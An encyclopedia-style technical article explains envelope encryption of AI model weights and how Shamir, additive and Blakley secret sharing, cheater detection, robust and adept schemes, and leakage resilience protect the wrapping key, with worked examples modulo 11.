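# Shamir secret sharing, threshold decryption and distributed key generation for keys that encrypt model weights

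## How model weights are encrypted and why the key is split

Secret sharing methods use cryptography to divide a secret among several parties so that only a large enough group can recover it. Adi Shamir published the best-known scheme, Shamir secret sharing, in 1979. Two later techniques build on the same idea. In threshold decryption, the parties jointly decrypt a message without reassembling the key. In distributed key generation, they jointly create a key that none of them ever knows in full. Companies use these methods for the master keys of certificate authorities and for cryptocurrency wallets. The methods also suit a newer kind of secret, the key that encrypts an AI model's weights.

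### The weight file and its thieves

A large language model is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and developers save them to disk as a checkpoint. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 TB. In its study of weight security, the US research institute RAND (2024) estimated that frontier models were in the terabyte range and expected them to grow.

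Someone who steals a model's weights needs only two more things to run it, according to RAND. One is computing power, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The other is the architecture, meaning the order and shape of the operations. Many engineers have to know this small piece of information, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights. Training a model from scratch is far more expensive, reportedly costing $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A stolen copy runs outside the developer's service, so the developer cannot monitor its use or close an abuser's account, and no one can recall it. By 2024, according to RAND, a model near the frontier of its day had already leaked irreversibly at least once, and perhaps twice.

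RAND grades a developer's defences on five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals who attack easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop the routine operations of the most capable state agencies, and level 5 should stop their highest-priority operations.

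In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays the newspaper's finding that their safeguards may work against criminals but could fail against skilled, government-backed hackers. The grade rests on the accounts of two unnamed people. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disputed it, saying RAND had no access to its internal systems. That objection casts more doubt on the exact grade than on the broader finding of weakness against states. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had already said that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added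 that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against them.

RAND recommends encrypting model weights at rest and in transit, with hardware-based encryption for stored copies. It also recommends restricted access, isolated storage, backups and regular integrity checks. Encryption at rest protects only the stored file, because a running model's weights are unencrypted in the memory of the accelerator chips.

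### Envelope encryption

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The standard symmetric cipher is AES, which works on blocks of 16 bytes. A 256-bit AES key has about 10^77 possible values, too many to try. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone who has the public key can encrypt, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. Public-key encryption is slow and handles only short messages, so people use it to encrypt other keys.

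Storage systems combine two layers of keys in a scheme that engineers call envelope encryption:

1. The system draws a random 256-bit data key for this one file.
2. It cuts the file into chunks and encrypts each chunk under the data key with AES-GCM.
3. It encrypts the data key under a second key, the wrapping key. The result is a few dozen bytes long.
4. It stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted chunks and erases the plain data key from memory.

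Reading the file reverses the order. Whoever controls the wrapping key recovers the data key, and the data key opens the chunks.

The chunks in step 2 are needed because GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) limits the size of each message. For each message, GCM takes a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key, and attaches a 32-bit block counter to it. AES encrypts the nonce and counter together once per block, producing a stream of random-looking bytes that GCM combines with the plaintext by exclusive-or. The counter allows 2^32 − 2 blocks of 16 bytes per message, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB, or about 68.7 GB. A 2 TB file therefore needs at least 30 chunks, each with its own nonce. Engineers would normally choose much smaller chunks so that many machines can load them in parallel. With 1 GiB chunks, the same file needs 1,863.

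If two chunks encrypted with the same key share a nonce, their keystreams are identical. An attacker can then XOR the two ciphertexts to get the XOR of the two stretches of weights, and can also work out how to forge messages. Each file has a new data key, so the chunk's number is a safe nonce.

GCM also computes a 16-byte tag for each chunk. If someone has altered even one bit, or if the decrypting machine has the wrong key, the tag almost certainly fails to match and decryption stops with an error. The tags alone don't show whether the last chunk is missing, so the system should include the total number of chunks in the data that each tag covers. Tags also don't protect against someone who knows the data key, because that person can compute valid tags for altered weights. The developer needs a separate digital signature on the file, or a hash (a short fingerprint) kept somewhere else, to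 detect those changes.

Encrypting the data key with a second key, the wrapping key, saves a great deal of work. To change who may open the file, the developer re-encrypts only the 32-byte data key, not the 2 TB of weights. The wrapping key can stay inside a tamper-resistant device, which never has to process the bulk data. If the wrapping key is the private half of a public-key pair, a training cluster can encrypt a new checkpoint every hour using the public half, and the private half is needed only when someone wants to read one. A new wrapping key does not shut out a person who has already copied the data key. To do that, the developer must encrypt the whole file again with a new data key, and even then that person can still read any old encrypted copy they hold.

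### Five custodians, any three

Encrypting model weights gives a thief a much smaller secret to steal. Sending 2 TB of weights over a one-gigabit link takes about four and a half hours, and RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender because it makes copying easier to notice. A 256-bit key is 64 characters in hexadecimal and fits in a photograph of a screen. The thief still needs the encrypted file, but people tend to guard encrypted files less closely and copy them to more places. Once the thief has that file, the security of the weights depends almost entirely on who holds the key.

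Suppose a developer has encrypted a 2 TB checkpoint and wants no single person to be able to open it. A dealer, the party that knows the whole key at the start, splits the key into five shares and gives one to each of five custodians, numbered 1 to 5. Recovering the key requires any three of the five shares. This is called a 3-of-5 threshold, or t-of-n in general. (Some papers use t for the number of corrupt holders the scheme tolerates, so recovery requires t + 1 shares.) The dealer may split either the data key or the wrapping key that encrypts it, and each is only a few dozen bytes long.

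A rough calculation shows why three was chosen. Assume that over some period each of the five custodians has a 5% chance of letting a thief copy their share and a separate 5% chance of losing it, and that what happens to one custodian's share doesn't affect the chances for the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance of losing the key |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian holds the key | 5% | 5% |
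| Five custodians each hold a full copy | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| Five shares, all five necessary | 0.00003% | 22.6% |
| Five shares, any three sufficient | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Keeping several copies of a key reduces the risk of loss but increases the risk of theft, while splitting it into shares that must all be present reduces the risk of theft but increases the risk of loss. The 3-of-5 arrangement cuts both risks to about a fortieth of those with a single custodian, but most of that reduction depends on the custodians' failures being independent. If all five keep their shares in the same brand of password manager, or if one administrator can reset all their accounts, a single flaw may expose every share at once, and the true risk rises back towards 5%.

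### Four properties and four attackers

A scheme for splitting keys can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to keep four properties apart.

Secrecy means that two custodians who pool their shares and also have the encrypted checkpoint still cannot read the weights. Under perfect secrecy, too few shares give no information about the key, however much computing power the attacker has. Computational security is weaker, because it holds only while some mathematical problem stays too hard to solve. Even when the key is shared with perfect secrecy, the checkpoint has only computational security, because it is encrypted with AES.

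Integrity means that the custodians either recover the original key and weights or get an error, never a plausible substitute. Robustness also requires that honest custodians get the right result even if some of the others send wrong data or nothing. A system that detects a false share and halts has integrity but not robustness. Availability means that enough custodians, shares and working machines exist and respond when the developer needs the weights. Either a fire or sabotage can make the weights unavailable.

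How much of this a scheme delivers depends on the attacker. The weakest attacker steals stored shares, for example by copying a backup drive or opening a safe, but does not interfere with anything. In the running case, one or two stolen shares are useless. But a share copied this year and two others copied three years later are enough to reconstruct the key, unless the custodians have replaced their shares in between.

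A dishonest custodian who holds a valid share and takes part in the procedure can submit a false number, refuse to answer at a critical moment, or collude with others. If the custodians send their shares to one another, the dishonest one can also wait for two honest colleagues to send theirs and then reconstruct the key.

A dishonest dealer has a harder time hiding than a dishonest custodian but has more power. The dealer can keep a copy of the key and use it without the custodians, whatever the threshold. The dealer can also hand out inconsistent shares, so that custodians 1, 2 and 3 recover one key and custodians 3, 4 and 5 recover another, and nobody would notice until they needed the key in an emergency.

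The last attacker, an intruder on the machine where decryption happens, needs no shares. This intruder waits until three honest custodians have approved a legitimate request, then copies the decrypted weights and, if the machine holds it, the key. Having five custodians instead of one protects much better against a thief of stored shares, but its only benefit against this intruder may be that the opportunity to copy comes only when three custodians agree.

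### The arithmetic underneath

Most methods for splitting keys use a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided (except by zero) without leaving the set. The simplest kind is arithmetic modulo a prime. Modulo 11, the numbers are 0 to 10, and every result is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 11. So 7 + 8 = 15 becomes 4, and 7 × 8 = 56 becomes 1. Because 7 × 8 gives 1, dividing by 7 is the same as multiplying by 8. For example, 3 ÷ 7 becomes 3 × 8 = 24, which leaves 2, and multiplying back gives 2 × 7 = 14, which leaves 3. The modulus must be prime for division to always work. Modulo 6, dividing by 2 fails because no number times 2 gives 1. A field needs at least 2^256 elements to hold a 256-bit key as a single number. A common alternative treats the key as 32 separate bytes and works in a field of 256 elements.

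Many public-key systems rely on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find an exponent from the resulting power. For example, the powers of 2 modulo 23 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which the cycle of eleven values repeats. Computing a power is quick even for enormous exponents, since repeated squaring handles a 256-bit exponent in at most about 500 multiplications. With eleven values, anyone can find by trial that 13 is 2^7, but for suitable primes of several thousand bits, no published method finds the exponent in a feasible time on an ordinary computer. The same is true of elliptic-curve cryptography, which replaces the powers with points on a curve and uses much shorter numbers. The exponent can therefore serve as a private key and the power as the public key. Because the cycle above has length 11, its exponents follow arithmetic modulo 11,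 which is again a finite field, so a dealer can split such a private key with the same methods as any other number.

Quantum computers are not the only reason to question how long the discrete logarithm will stay hard. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but said that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, are unaffected and that there is no immediate threat to the public. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that US agencies had also ruled out an "immediate and widespread threat" three days earlier. The accompanying guidance from the National Security Agency (NSA) did not describe any algorithm as broken. But *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans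 for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes a blunter warning from Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. He advised assuming that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, the other widespread public-key system, could be at risk.

The danger to an encrypted checkpoint lies in the wrapping key. A data key under a symmetric wrapping key is safer, because AES-256 remains on the NSA's list of quantum-resistant algorithms, and Stern (2026) does not expect that list to change much during the transition. If the wrapping key is an elliptic-curve key, an attacker can copy the encrypted file and its wrapped key today, and no later repair can protect those copies. The attacker can keep them until a method for solving the discrete logarithm is found, then decrypt the file without any of the five custodians.

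## Shamir and additive secret sharing

A dealer can split a key among n custodians without assuming that the discrete logarithm, or any other problem, will stay hard to solve. The simplest method is additive sharing. The dealer draws n − 1 random numbers from a finite field and gives one to each custodian except the last, who receives the number that makes all n shares add up to the key.

To share the secret 7 additively modulo 11, the dealer draws random shares 3, 10, 6 and 1 for custodians 1 to 4. These add up to 20, which is 9 modulo 11, so custodian 5 gets 9 to bring the total to 18, or 7 modulo 11. If custodian 2 is absent, the other four shares add up to 19, or 8 modulo 11. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 then fits exactly one value of the missing share, and the dealer was equally likely to draw any of those values, so the four custodians know no more about the secret than an outsider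 does.

For a 256-bit key, engineers usually replace addition with exclusive-or (XOR). The dealer draws four random 256-bit strings as shares and XORs them all with the key to get the fifth. As Rosulek points out in the textbook chapter *Secret Sharing*, the two-holder version is the one-time pad, a perfectly secret cipher, with one share as the pad and the other as the ciphertext.

Additive sharing needs every share, so losing one makes the key unrecoverable. Karnin, Greene and Hellman (1983), in *On Secret Sharing Systems*, called this the "silverfish threat", after an insect that eats punch cards. If each of five custodians independently has a 5% chance of losing their share, the chance of losing the key is 22.6%.

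Cutting the key into five pieces also makes all five custodians necessary, but is much weaker because each piece is made up of bits of the key. Four custodians who combine their pieces of a 256-bit key are missing at most 52 bits. A machine that tests a billion keys a second can try all 2^52 possibilities in 52 days, and it can recognize the right key by checking the GCM tag on any chunk of the checkpoint. With additive shares, the four would still have to search all 2^256 keys.

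A dealer can build a 3-of-5 threshold from additive sharing, but each custodian then has to store several numbers. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys. To apply the same method to a 3-of-5 threshold, the dealer splits the key additively into ten parts, one for each pair of custodians, and gives each part to the three custodians outside that pair. Any two custodians lack the part that belongs to their pair, while any three have all ten. Each custodian stores six numbers, which is manageable with five custodians but impractical with fifty. Shamir's scheme needs only one number per custodian.

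### Shamir's polynomial

Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a parabola. In general, t points with different x values determine exactly one polynomial of degree at most t − 1. Shamir hides the secret in such a polynomial:

1. The dealer picks a public prime p, larger than both the secret s and the number of holders n.
2. The dealer draws t − 1 coefficients independently and uniformly from 0 to p − 1 and forms f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹.
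3. Holder i receives the share f(i) modulo p, for i = 1 to n, and the dealer erases the polynomial.

The secret is f(0), so no holder may have the number 0.

For the five custodians, let p = 11 and s = 7, and suppose the dealer draws 5 and 3. The polynomial is then f(x) = 7 + 5x + 3x². Its value at x = 1 is 15, which is 4 modulo 11, and its value at x = 2 is 29, which is 7 modulo 11. The five shares are 4, 7, 5, 9 and 8. Custodian 2 cannot tell that their share happens to equal the secret.

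Custodians 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by Lagrange interpolation, which builds the polynomial from its points. For custodian 1, they use the expression (x − 2)(x − 3) / ((1 − 2)(1 − 3)), which equals 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2 and x = 3. They form matching expressions for the other two custodians, multiply each expression by its custodian's share, and add the results. The sum has degree at most 2 and passes through all three points. It is the only such polynomial, because the difference of two different ones would be zero at three places, and a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2 has at most two zeros.

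They need the value only at x = 0, so the whole calculation shrinks to one multiplier per custodian, the Lagrange coefficient. For custodian i, it is the product of j / (j − i) over all the other custodians j who take part:

- Custodian 1: (2 × 3) / ((2 − 1)(3 − 1)) = 6/2 = 3
- Custodian 2: (1 × 3) / ((1 − 2)(3 − 2)) = 3/(−1) = −3
- Custodian 3: (1 × 2) / ((1 − 3)(2 − 3)) = 2/2 = 1

The secret is 3 × 4 − 3 × 7 + 1 × 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

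Custodians 2, 4 and 5 use different coefficients, which are 10/3, −5 and 8/3. Dividing by 3 modulo 11 means multiplying by 4, so the coefficients become 7, 6 and 10. Then 7 × 7 + 6 × 9 + 10 × 8 = 183, which again leaves 7 modulo 11. The coefficients depend only on who takes part, so anyone can compute them in advance and publish them.

Shamir recommended splitting a key into n = 2t − 1 shares, where t is the number needed to recover it, as in a 3-of-5 split. The key then survives the loss of any t − 1 shares and stays secret if any t − 1 are stolen. An organisation that fears theft more than loss can set the threshold higher. According to Rosulek, ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, split a master key across smart cards held by seven people, any five of whom can recover it. The key stays secret if four people's cards are stolen, but it survives the loss of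 only two people's cards.

The dealer can also add a sixth custodian later if someone has kept the polynomial or three custodians rebuild it. The new share is f(6) = 145, which reduces to 2 modulo the prime, and the other five shares don't change. Removing a custodian is harder because, as Shamir noted, a share is deleted only when its holder makes it inaccessible to everyone, including himself.

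Shares from two separate splits cannot be combined to recover the secret, even if the secret was 7 both times, because the dealer drew a new polynomial for each split. Custodians who keep an old share beside a current one should therefore label each with the split it came from.

### Why two custodians learn nothing

Suppose custodians 1 and 2 pool their shares, 4 and 7. They know the prime, the threshold and the method, and they lack only the dealer's random coefficients. For every possible secret they can find exactly one polynomial that fits what they have:

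| Possible secret | Polynomial that gives 4 and 7 | Share custodian 3 would then hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 10x + 5x² | 9 |
| 1 | 1 + 3x + 0x² | 10 |
| 2 | 2 + 7x + 6x² | 0 |
| 3 | 3 + 0x + x² | 1 |
| 4 | 4 + 4x + 7x² | 2 |
| 5 | 5 + 8x + 2x² | 3 |
| 6 | 6 + x + 8x² | 4 |
| 7 | 7 + 5x + 3x² | 5 |
| 8 | 8 + 9x + 9x² | 6 |
| 9 | 9 + 2x + 4x² | 7 |
| 10 | 10 + 6x + 10x² | 8 |

For each possible secret, the dealer had 11 × 11 = 121 equally likely pairs of coefficients to choose from, and exactly one pair produces the shares 4 and 7. The two custodians would therefore see these shares with probability 1/121 whatever the secret was, so the shares give them no reason to prefer one secret to another. Biased coefficients can leak information about the secret. The row for secret 1 has no x² term, so a dealer who always chose a nonzero x² coefficient would let the custodians rule out that secret.

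The general proof replaces 11 by p and 2 by t − 1. Fix any t − 1 holders and any values for their shares. For each candidate secret s, the t points made up of those shares and (0, s) determine exactly one polynomial of degree at most t − 1. The dealer chooses each polynomial with constant term s with probability 1/pᵗ⁻¹, so these particular shares appear with that probability whatever s is. Seeing them therefore leaves the odds between any two secrets unchanged:

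P(secret = s | any t − 1 shares) = P(secret = s)

This equation is the definition of perfect secrecy for a threshold scheme. It also covers an attacker who starts with partial knowledge. If the attacker already believed that the key was one of two candidates, with odds of three to one between them, two stolen shares leave those odds unchanged. Fewer than t − 1 shares cannot help either, since a larger set would reveal at least as much. Ribeiro stresses in the lecture notes *Secret sharing* that the argument uses no computational assumption. It relies only on counting polynomials, so it holds however much computing power the attacker has.

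The proof depends on working in a finite field. In ordinary arithmetic, custodian 2's share would be 29 and custodian 5's would be 107. Since 29 is s + 2a₁ + 4a₂, and the last two terms are even, custodian 2 would know that the secret is odd. Since 107 is s + 5a₁ + 25a₂, custodian 5 would know that the secret leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The only number from 0 to 10 that fits both facts is 7, so two custodians could together recover the secret even though the threshold is three. Modulo 11, every number is a multiple of both 2 and 5, so neither custodian can rule out any secret this way.

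### How long a share must be

The table's last column contains each number from 0 to 10 exactly once. In any perfectly secret scheme, a share must have at least as many possible values as the secret. Suppose custodian 3's share could take only eight values while the secret could take eleven. Custodians 1 and 2 could run the recovery procedure with each of the eight values. They would get at most eight different secrets, so they could rule out at least three.

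Each share of a 256-bit key must be at least 256 bits long. If the shares were 128 bits long, two custodians could in principle narrow the possible keys from 2^256 to 2^128. Karnin and colleagues used information theory to prove that in every threshold scheme, not only those based on polynomials, a share must carry at least as much uncertainty, measured in bits, as the secret does.

Shamir's scheme meets this limit. If the dealer treats the key as 32 bytes and shares each byte separately in the field of 256 elements, every custodian stores 32 bytes plus a custodian number. The field has 255 nonzero elements, so it allows up to 255 custodians. Five shares of the key total only 160 bytes, but five shares of a 2 TB file would total 10 TB.

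### Blakley's planes

George Blakley independently published a geometric threshold scheme in June 1979, a few months before Shamir's paper appeared. For a threshold of two, the dealer picks a point in the plane whose first coordinate is the secret and gives each holder a different line through it. For example, working modulo 11 with the point (7, 4), the dealer could give one holder the line y = 2x + 1 and another the line y = 5x + 2. Together they solve 2x + 1 = 5x + 2 and find x = 7. Either line alone contains one point for every x from 0 to 10, so a single holder learns nothing about the secret.

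For a threshold of three, the point lies in three-dimensional space and each share is a plane. In the general procedure described in *Lecture 8* (Block, 2026), the dealer draws t − 1 random slopes for each holder, then computes the constant that makes that holder's plane pass through the point. A share consists of the slopes and the constant, t field elements in total, so each of the five custodians would store 96 bytes for a 256-bit key instead of 32. The dealer must also check the slopes, because with an unlucky draw three planes may fail to meet in a single point, or two custodians may be able to work out the secret by themselves.

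Shamir's and Blakley's schemes are closely related. Custodian 3's Shamir share gives the equation s + 3a₁ + 9a₂ = 5, which describes a plane if s, a₁ and a₂ are the coordinates of an unknown point. The custodian's number fixes the plane's slopes, so nobody needs to store them, and any three such planes meet in exactly one point. Karnin and colleagues formalized this connection with a general scheme that includes Shamir's as a special case and can also be read as Blakley's without the element of chance.

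### Calculating with shares

Because every share is a sum of fixed multiples of the secret and the coefficients, holders can do some arithmetic on secrets without recovering them. Suppose the dealer also shares the number 6, with the polynomial g(x) = 6 + 2x + x². Each custodian adds the two shares it holds, and nobody sends anything to anyone:

| | Custodian 1 | Custodian 2 | Custodian 3 | Custodian 4 | Custodian 5 |
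|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 7 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Shares of 6 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Sums, modulo 11 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Custodians 1, 2 and 3 apply their usual coefficients to the sums and get 3 × 2 − 3 × 10 + 4 = −20, which is 2 modulo 11. The secrets add up to 13, which is also 2 modulo 11. The method works because f + g is a polynomial of degree at most 2 whose constant term is the sum of the two secrets. If the two secrets had different thresholds, the higher one would apply to the sum.

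Cryptographers call this property linearity. In *Distributed Protocols*, Villar (2025) states that custodians can compute shares of any linear combination of shared secrets, as long as everyone knows the multipliers. To obtain shares of 2s + 3s′, custodian 1 computes 2 × 4 + 3 × 9 = 35, which is 2 modulo 11, and the others do the same with their own shares. To add a public constant to the secret, each custodian adds that constant to its share.

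One use is to replace the shares without changing the key. The dealer shares the number 0 with a fresh random polynomial, and each custodian adds the new share to the old one. The secret is still 7, but a thief who copied one share before the change and two after it cannot combine them to recover it. Shamir recommended making such changes frequently.

Multiplying shared secrets is harder than adding them. The product of f and g has degree 4, so if each custodian multiplied its two shares, recovering the product of the secrets would take all five custodians. AES contains nonlinear steps, so custodians cannot run it on their shares as easily as they can add.

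Public-key decryption suits linearity better, because its central step raises a number to a secret power. Take the powers of 2 modulo 23, whose exponents follow arithmetic modulo 11, and let the shared secret 7 be a private key. The public key is 2⁷, which leaves 13. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 keep their shares to themselves and publish only 2⁴ = 16, 2⁷ = 13 and 2⁵ = 9. Anyone can now use the Lagrange coefficients as exponents:

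16³ × 13⁻³ × 9¹ = 2^(3×4 − 3×7 + 1×5) = 2⁻⁴ = 2⁷ = 13 (modulo 23)

The result is 2 raised to the secret, although no one has reconstructed the secret. In a group of realistic size, an observer would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to recover the shares from these values. Threshold decryption does the same calculation with part of the ciphertext in place of the 2.

### What perfect secrecy covers

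For the 2 TB checkpoint, perfect secrecy means that two of the five shares reveal nothing about the data key, even to someone with a quantum computer or new mathematics, provided that the dealer's coefficients were truly random. If the dealer generates the coefficients from a short random seed, the scheme is only computationally secure.

The encrypted file still has only the computational security of AES. Two dishonest custodians who have the ciphertext must break AES to read the file, just as an outsider would. If the custodians share a private wrapping key instead of the data key, that key's secrecy is also only computational, because the public key determines it, as 13 determines 7 in the example above.

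Delivery can also weaken the guarantee, because the proof assumes that each share reaches its holder in secret. Rosulek notes that the definition doesn't specify how the dealer should arrange this. If the dealer sends the shares over connections protected by elliptic-curve cryptography, an eavesdropper who records three of them can rebuild the key once that cryptography is broken. Handing the shares over in person avoids this problem.

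The guarantee also ends wherever three shares are combined. Shamir imagined a company whose executives carry their shares on magnetic cards and insert any three into a machine that signs cheques. The machine rebuilds the signature key, uses it and destroys it. An intruder could copy the entire key during any signature, so Shamir's argument that the machine holds no secrets and therefore needs no protection against inspection is true only while the machine is idle.

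## Tampered shares, leaked bits and coding errors

Perfect secrecy limits what two custodians can learn, but Shamir's scheme does not stop one custodian from corrupting the recovered secret. The recovery formula returns an answer for any three numbers, so if one of them is false, the answer is wrong and the calculation gives no sign of the error.

### How one custodian can cheat the others

In the example modulo 11, custodians 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 4, 7 and 5 and recover the secret as 3 × 4 − 3 × 7 + 1 × 5, which is 7 modulo 11. Suppose custodian 3 adds 4 to their share and submits 9, so the result becomes 12 − 21 + 9 = 0. Custodian 3's Lagrange coefficient is 1, so adding any amount d to the share shifts the result by d. The two honest custodians get 0, which looks like a plausible secret. Custodian 3 subtracts 4 from it to get 7 modulo 11, and is the only one who knows the real secret.

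*How To Share a Secret with Cheaters* (Tompa and Woll, 1988) described this attack and showed that a larger prime does not prevent it. A cheater who knows who else is taking part can work out all the coefficients and shift the result by exactly −1. Unless the secret was 0, the new value is still in the range of possible secrets, so a range check won't detect the change even if the prime is much larger than that range.

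When the custodians try to decrypt the checkpoint with a wrong key, the GCM tag check fails, so they know something is wrong. The failed check doesn't identify who submitted a false share, however, and a cheater who saw the wrong key can correct it and decrypt any copy of the file. If the custodians instead enter their shares into a machine that tries the key and reports only an error, the cheater blocks decryption but learns nothing.

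Worse, a custodian who already knows the key can choose the key that the others recover. To change the recovered key from 7 to 2, custodian 3 subtracts 5 from their share. If they have also replaced the checkpoint with altered weights encrypted under the new key, every tag matches and the others load the wrong model. Only a separate signature or hash of the weights would expose the swap.

### Detecting and correcting false shares

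The dealer can sign each share, together with the custodian's number and a label for the split. The custodians then reject any share without a valid signature and know who submitted it. Tompa and Woll objected that signatures depend on unproven assumptions, which Shamir's scheme avoids. This objection matters less for model weights, whose secrecy already depends on AES, but an elliptic-curve signature would add an assumption that may fail sooner.

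Their own remedy needs no such assumption. The dealer gives each custodian a secret random number x in place of the public numbers 1 to 5, and the share becomes the pair (x, f(x)). A cheater who doesn't know the others' x values cannot calculate how far a false share will shift the result. If the prime is also much larger than the range of secrets, a false share almost certainly produces a result outside that range. With N possible secrets and a threshold of t, a prime larger than (N − 1)(t − 1)/ε + t (and larger than n) keeps the chance of successful deception below ε, even if t − 1 cheaters work together and know the whole polynomial. For a 256-bit key, a threshold of three and ε = 2^−80, the prime needs about 338 bits, and each share grows from 32 bytes to about 85.

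This method detects cheating, but the cheater still gets the key. To prevent that, Tompa and Woll hid the key at a random position in a long series of identical dummy values and split each entry separately. The custodians recover the entries one at a time and stop at the first result that isn't the dummy value. A cheater has to guess which round contains the key, because a false share in any earlier round almost certainly ends the procedure before the key appears. With 1,000 rounds, the cheater's chance of success is about 0.1%, and each custodian stores about 85 kB. The custodians must submit their shares simultaneously in each round, since a cheater who sees the others' shares first can recognize the right round.

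If more than three custodians take part, the extra shares can also correct errors. Shamir's shares form a codeword of a Reed–Solomon code, which is an error-correcting code. With n shares and a threshold of t, a decoder can correct up to (n − t)/2 wrong shares, rounded down, which is one in the 3-of-5 case. If all five custodians take part and custodian 3 again submits 9 instead of 5, there are ten ways to choose three shares. The four that exclude custodian 3 all give 7, while the six that include custodian 3 give 0, 10, 2, 8, 9 and 3. The true polynomial passes through four of the five submitted points. Any other polynomial of degree at most 2 passes through at most three, because it meets the true one in at most two places.

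Two cheaters can defeat the decoder. If custodian 3 adds 2 and custodian 4 adds 6, the five submitted shares are 4, 7, 7, 4 and 8. The polynomial 9 + 2x + 4x² passes through the first four, so the decoder returns 9 and marks custodian 5's honest share as wrong. The cheaters don't need to know the secret or anyone else's share to do this.

Protecting against two false shares with the same threshold would take either seven custodians or extra data in each share. Bishop and Pastro note in *Robust Secret Sharing Schemes Against Local Adversaries* that when between a third and half of the custodians are corrupt, shares must be longer than the secret and recovery must have some chance of error. If the corrupt custodians are one fewer than the honest ones, as when two out of five are corrupt, an error chance of 2^−80 requires at least 336 bits per share for a 256-bit key.

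The custodians can use the encrypted checkpoint for the extra check. They can try the key from each of the ten groups of three shares on one chunk and keep the key that verifies the chunk's GCM tag. This works as long as at least three of the five shares are correct and the cheaters haven't replaced the chunk.

### Adept secret sharing

In *Reimagining Secret Sharing*, Bellare, Dai and Rogaway (2020) redesigned the whole procedure so that users wouldn't have to add such checks themselves. They had journalists and whistleblowers in mind. In one of their scenarios, a missing journalist has left an archive for two colleagues, but an intelligence agency replaces a share on a hacked phone, and the colleagues unknowingly open a different archive.

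Their design, called adept secret sharing, has three aims. A share should fit at most one secret, whatever the other holders submit. Recovery should succeed, and identify the valid shares, whenever there is only one explanation for the shares submitted. The secret should also stay as private as possible if the dealer's random numbers are poor. The dealer proceeds as follows:

1. The dealer hashes the secret, a random input, the threshold rule and an optional label together. The output provides an encryption key, a seed and a check value.
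2. The dealer encrypts the secret and the random input under the encryption key.
3. The dealer splits the encryption key with Shamir's scheme, using the seed to generate the coefficients.
4. Each holder receives one Shamir share with the encrypted data and the check value.

To recover the secret, the holders rebuild the encryption key, decrypt the secret and the random input, and repeat the dealer's calculation. They accept the result only if the hash output matches and the calculation exactly reproduces every share they used. If some shares fail, the program tries other groups of shares and returns a secret only if there is a single explanation for the shares submitted. In the worst case it examines 2^n groups, or only 32 for five holders. It can correct two false shares out of five, one more than the Reed–Solomon decoder. The holders should specify the expected threshold, because a cheater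 could otherwise submit a valid share from a different split with a threshold of one.

Adept secret sharing gives up perfect secrecy, since its privacy depends on a hash function and a cipher. In return, an unpredictable secret stays private even if the dealer's random input is weak. A failed recovery also produces no altered key for a cheater to correct, although a cheater who sees two other shares can still combine them with their own genuine share to recover the key. Bellare and colleagues did not implement the scheme, but the GitHub user jakecraige has published an implementation.

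### A bit from every share

Perfect secrecy protects against an attacker who has up to two complete shares and knows nothing about the others. But devices can leak a little about every share, for example through the time a calculation takes or the power it uses. Cryptographers call this local leakage.

The effect of leaked bits depends on the field. In a field of characteristic 2, such as the 256-element field that many programs use for bytes, addition is exclusive-or (XOR). Each byte of the key is the XOR of three products, one for each share multiplied by its Lagrange coefficient. Each bit of a product is the XOR of certain bits of that share. An attacker who learns the XOR of the right bits from each of the three shares, which is one bit of information per share, can therefore compute one bit of the key.

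This is especially easy for custodians 1, 2 and 3. Because 1 XOR 2 is 3, all three coefficients equal 1 in this field, so the key is the XOR of the three shares. An attacker who learns the lowest bit of every byte in those shares gets 32 of the key's 256 bits.

Different custodian numbers can prevent this. *Partial Derandomization for Leakage-Resilient Shamir’s Secret Sharing over Composite Order Fields* (Venkitesh, 2026) generates them from a random starting number by repeatedly applying αx/(x + 1), where α is a fixed element of the field. With a good starting number, one stored bit from each share reveals nothing about the secret. For five custodians and a field of 2^256 elements, fewer than 2^48 starting numbers are bad. That bound is larger than the 256-element field, so it guarantees nothing there. The method also doesn't stop an attacker who can learn the XOR of several bits within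 a share.

With enough share holders, small leaks from each share can reveal the whole secret. Guruswami and Wootters developed algorithms that repair Reed–Solomon codes by rebuilding a lost piece of data from small amounts of information about the other pieces. *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (Nguyen, 2026) explains that such algorithms can recover a whole secret from one bit per share in some fields of characteristic 2. Five custodians are too few for this, because five bits cannot determine even one byte.

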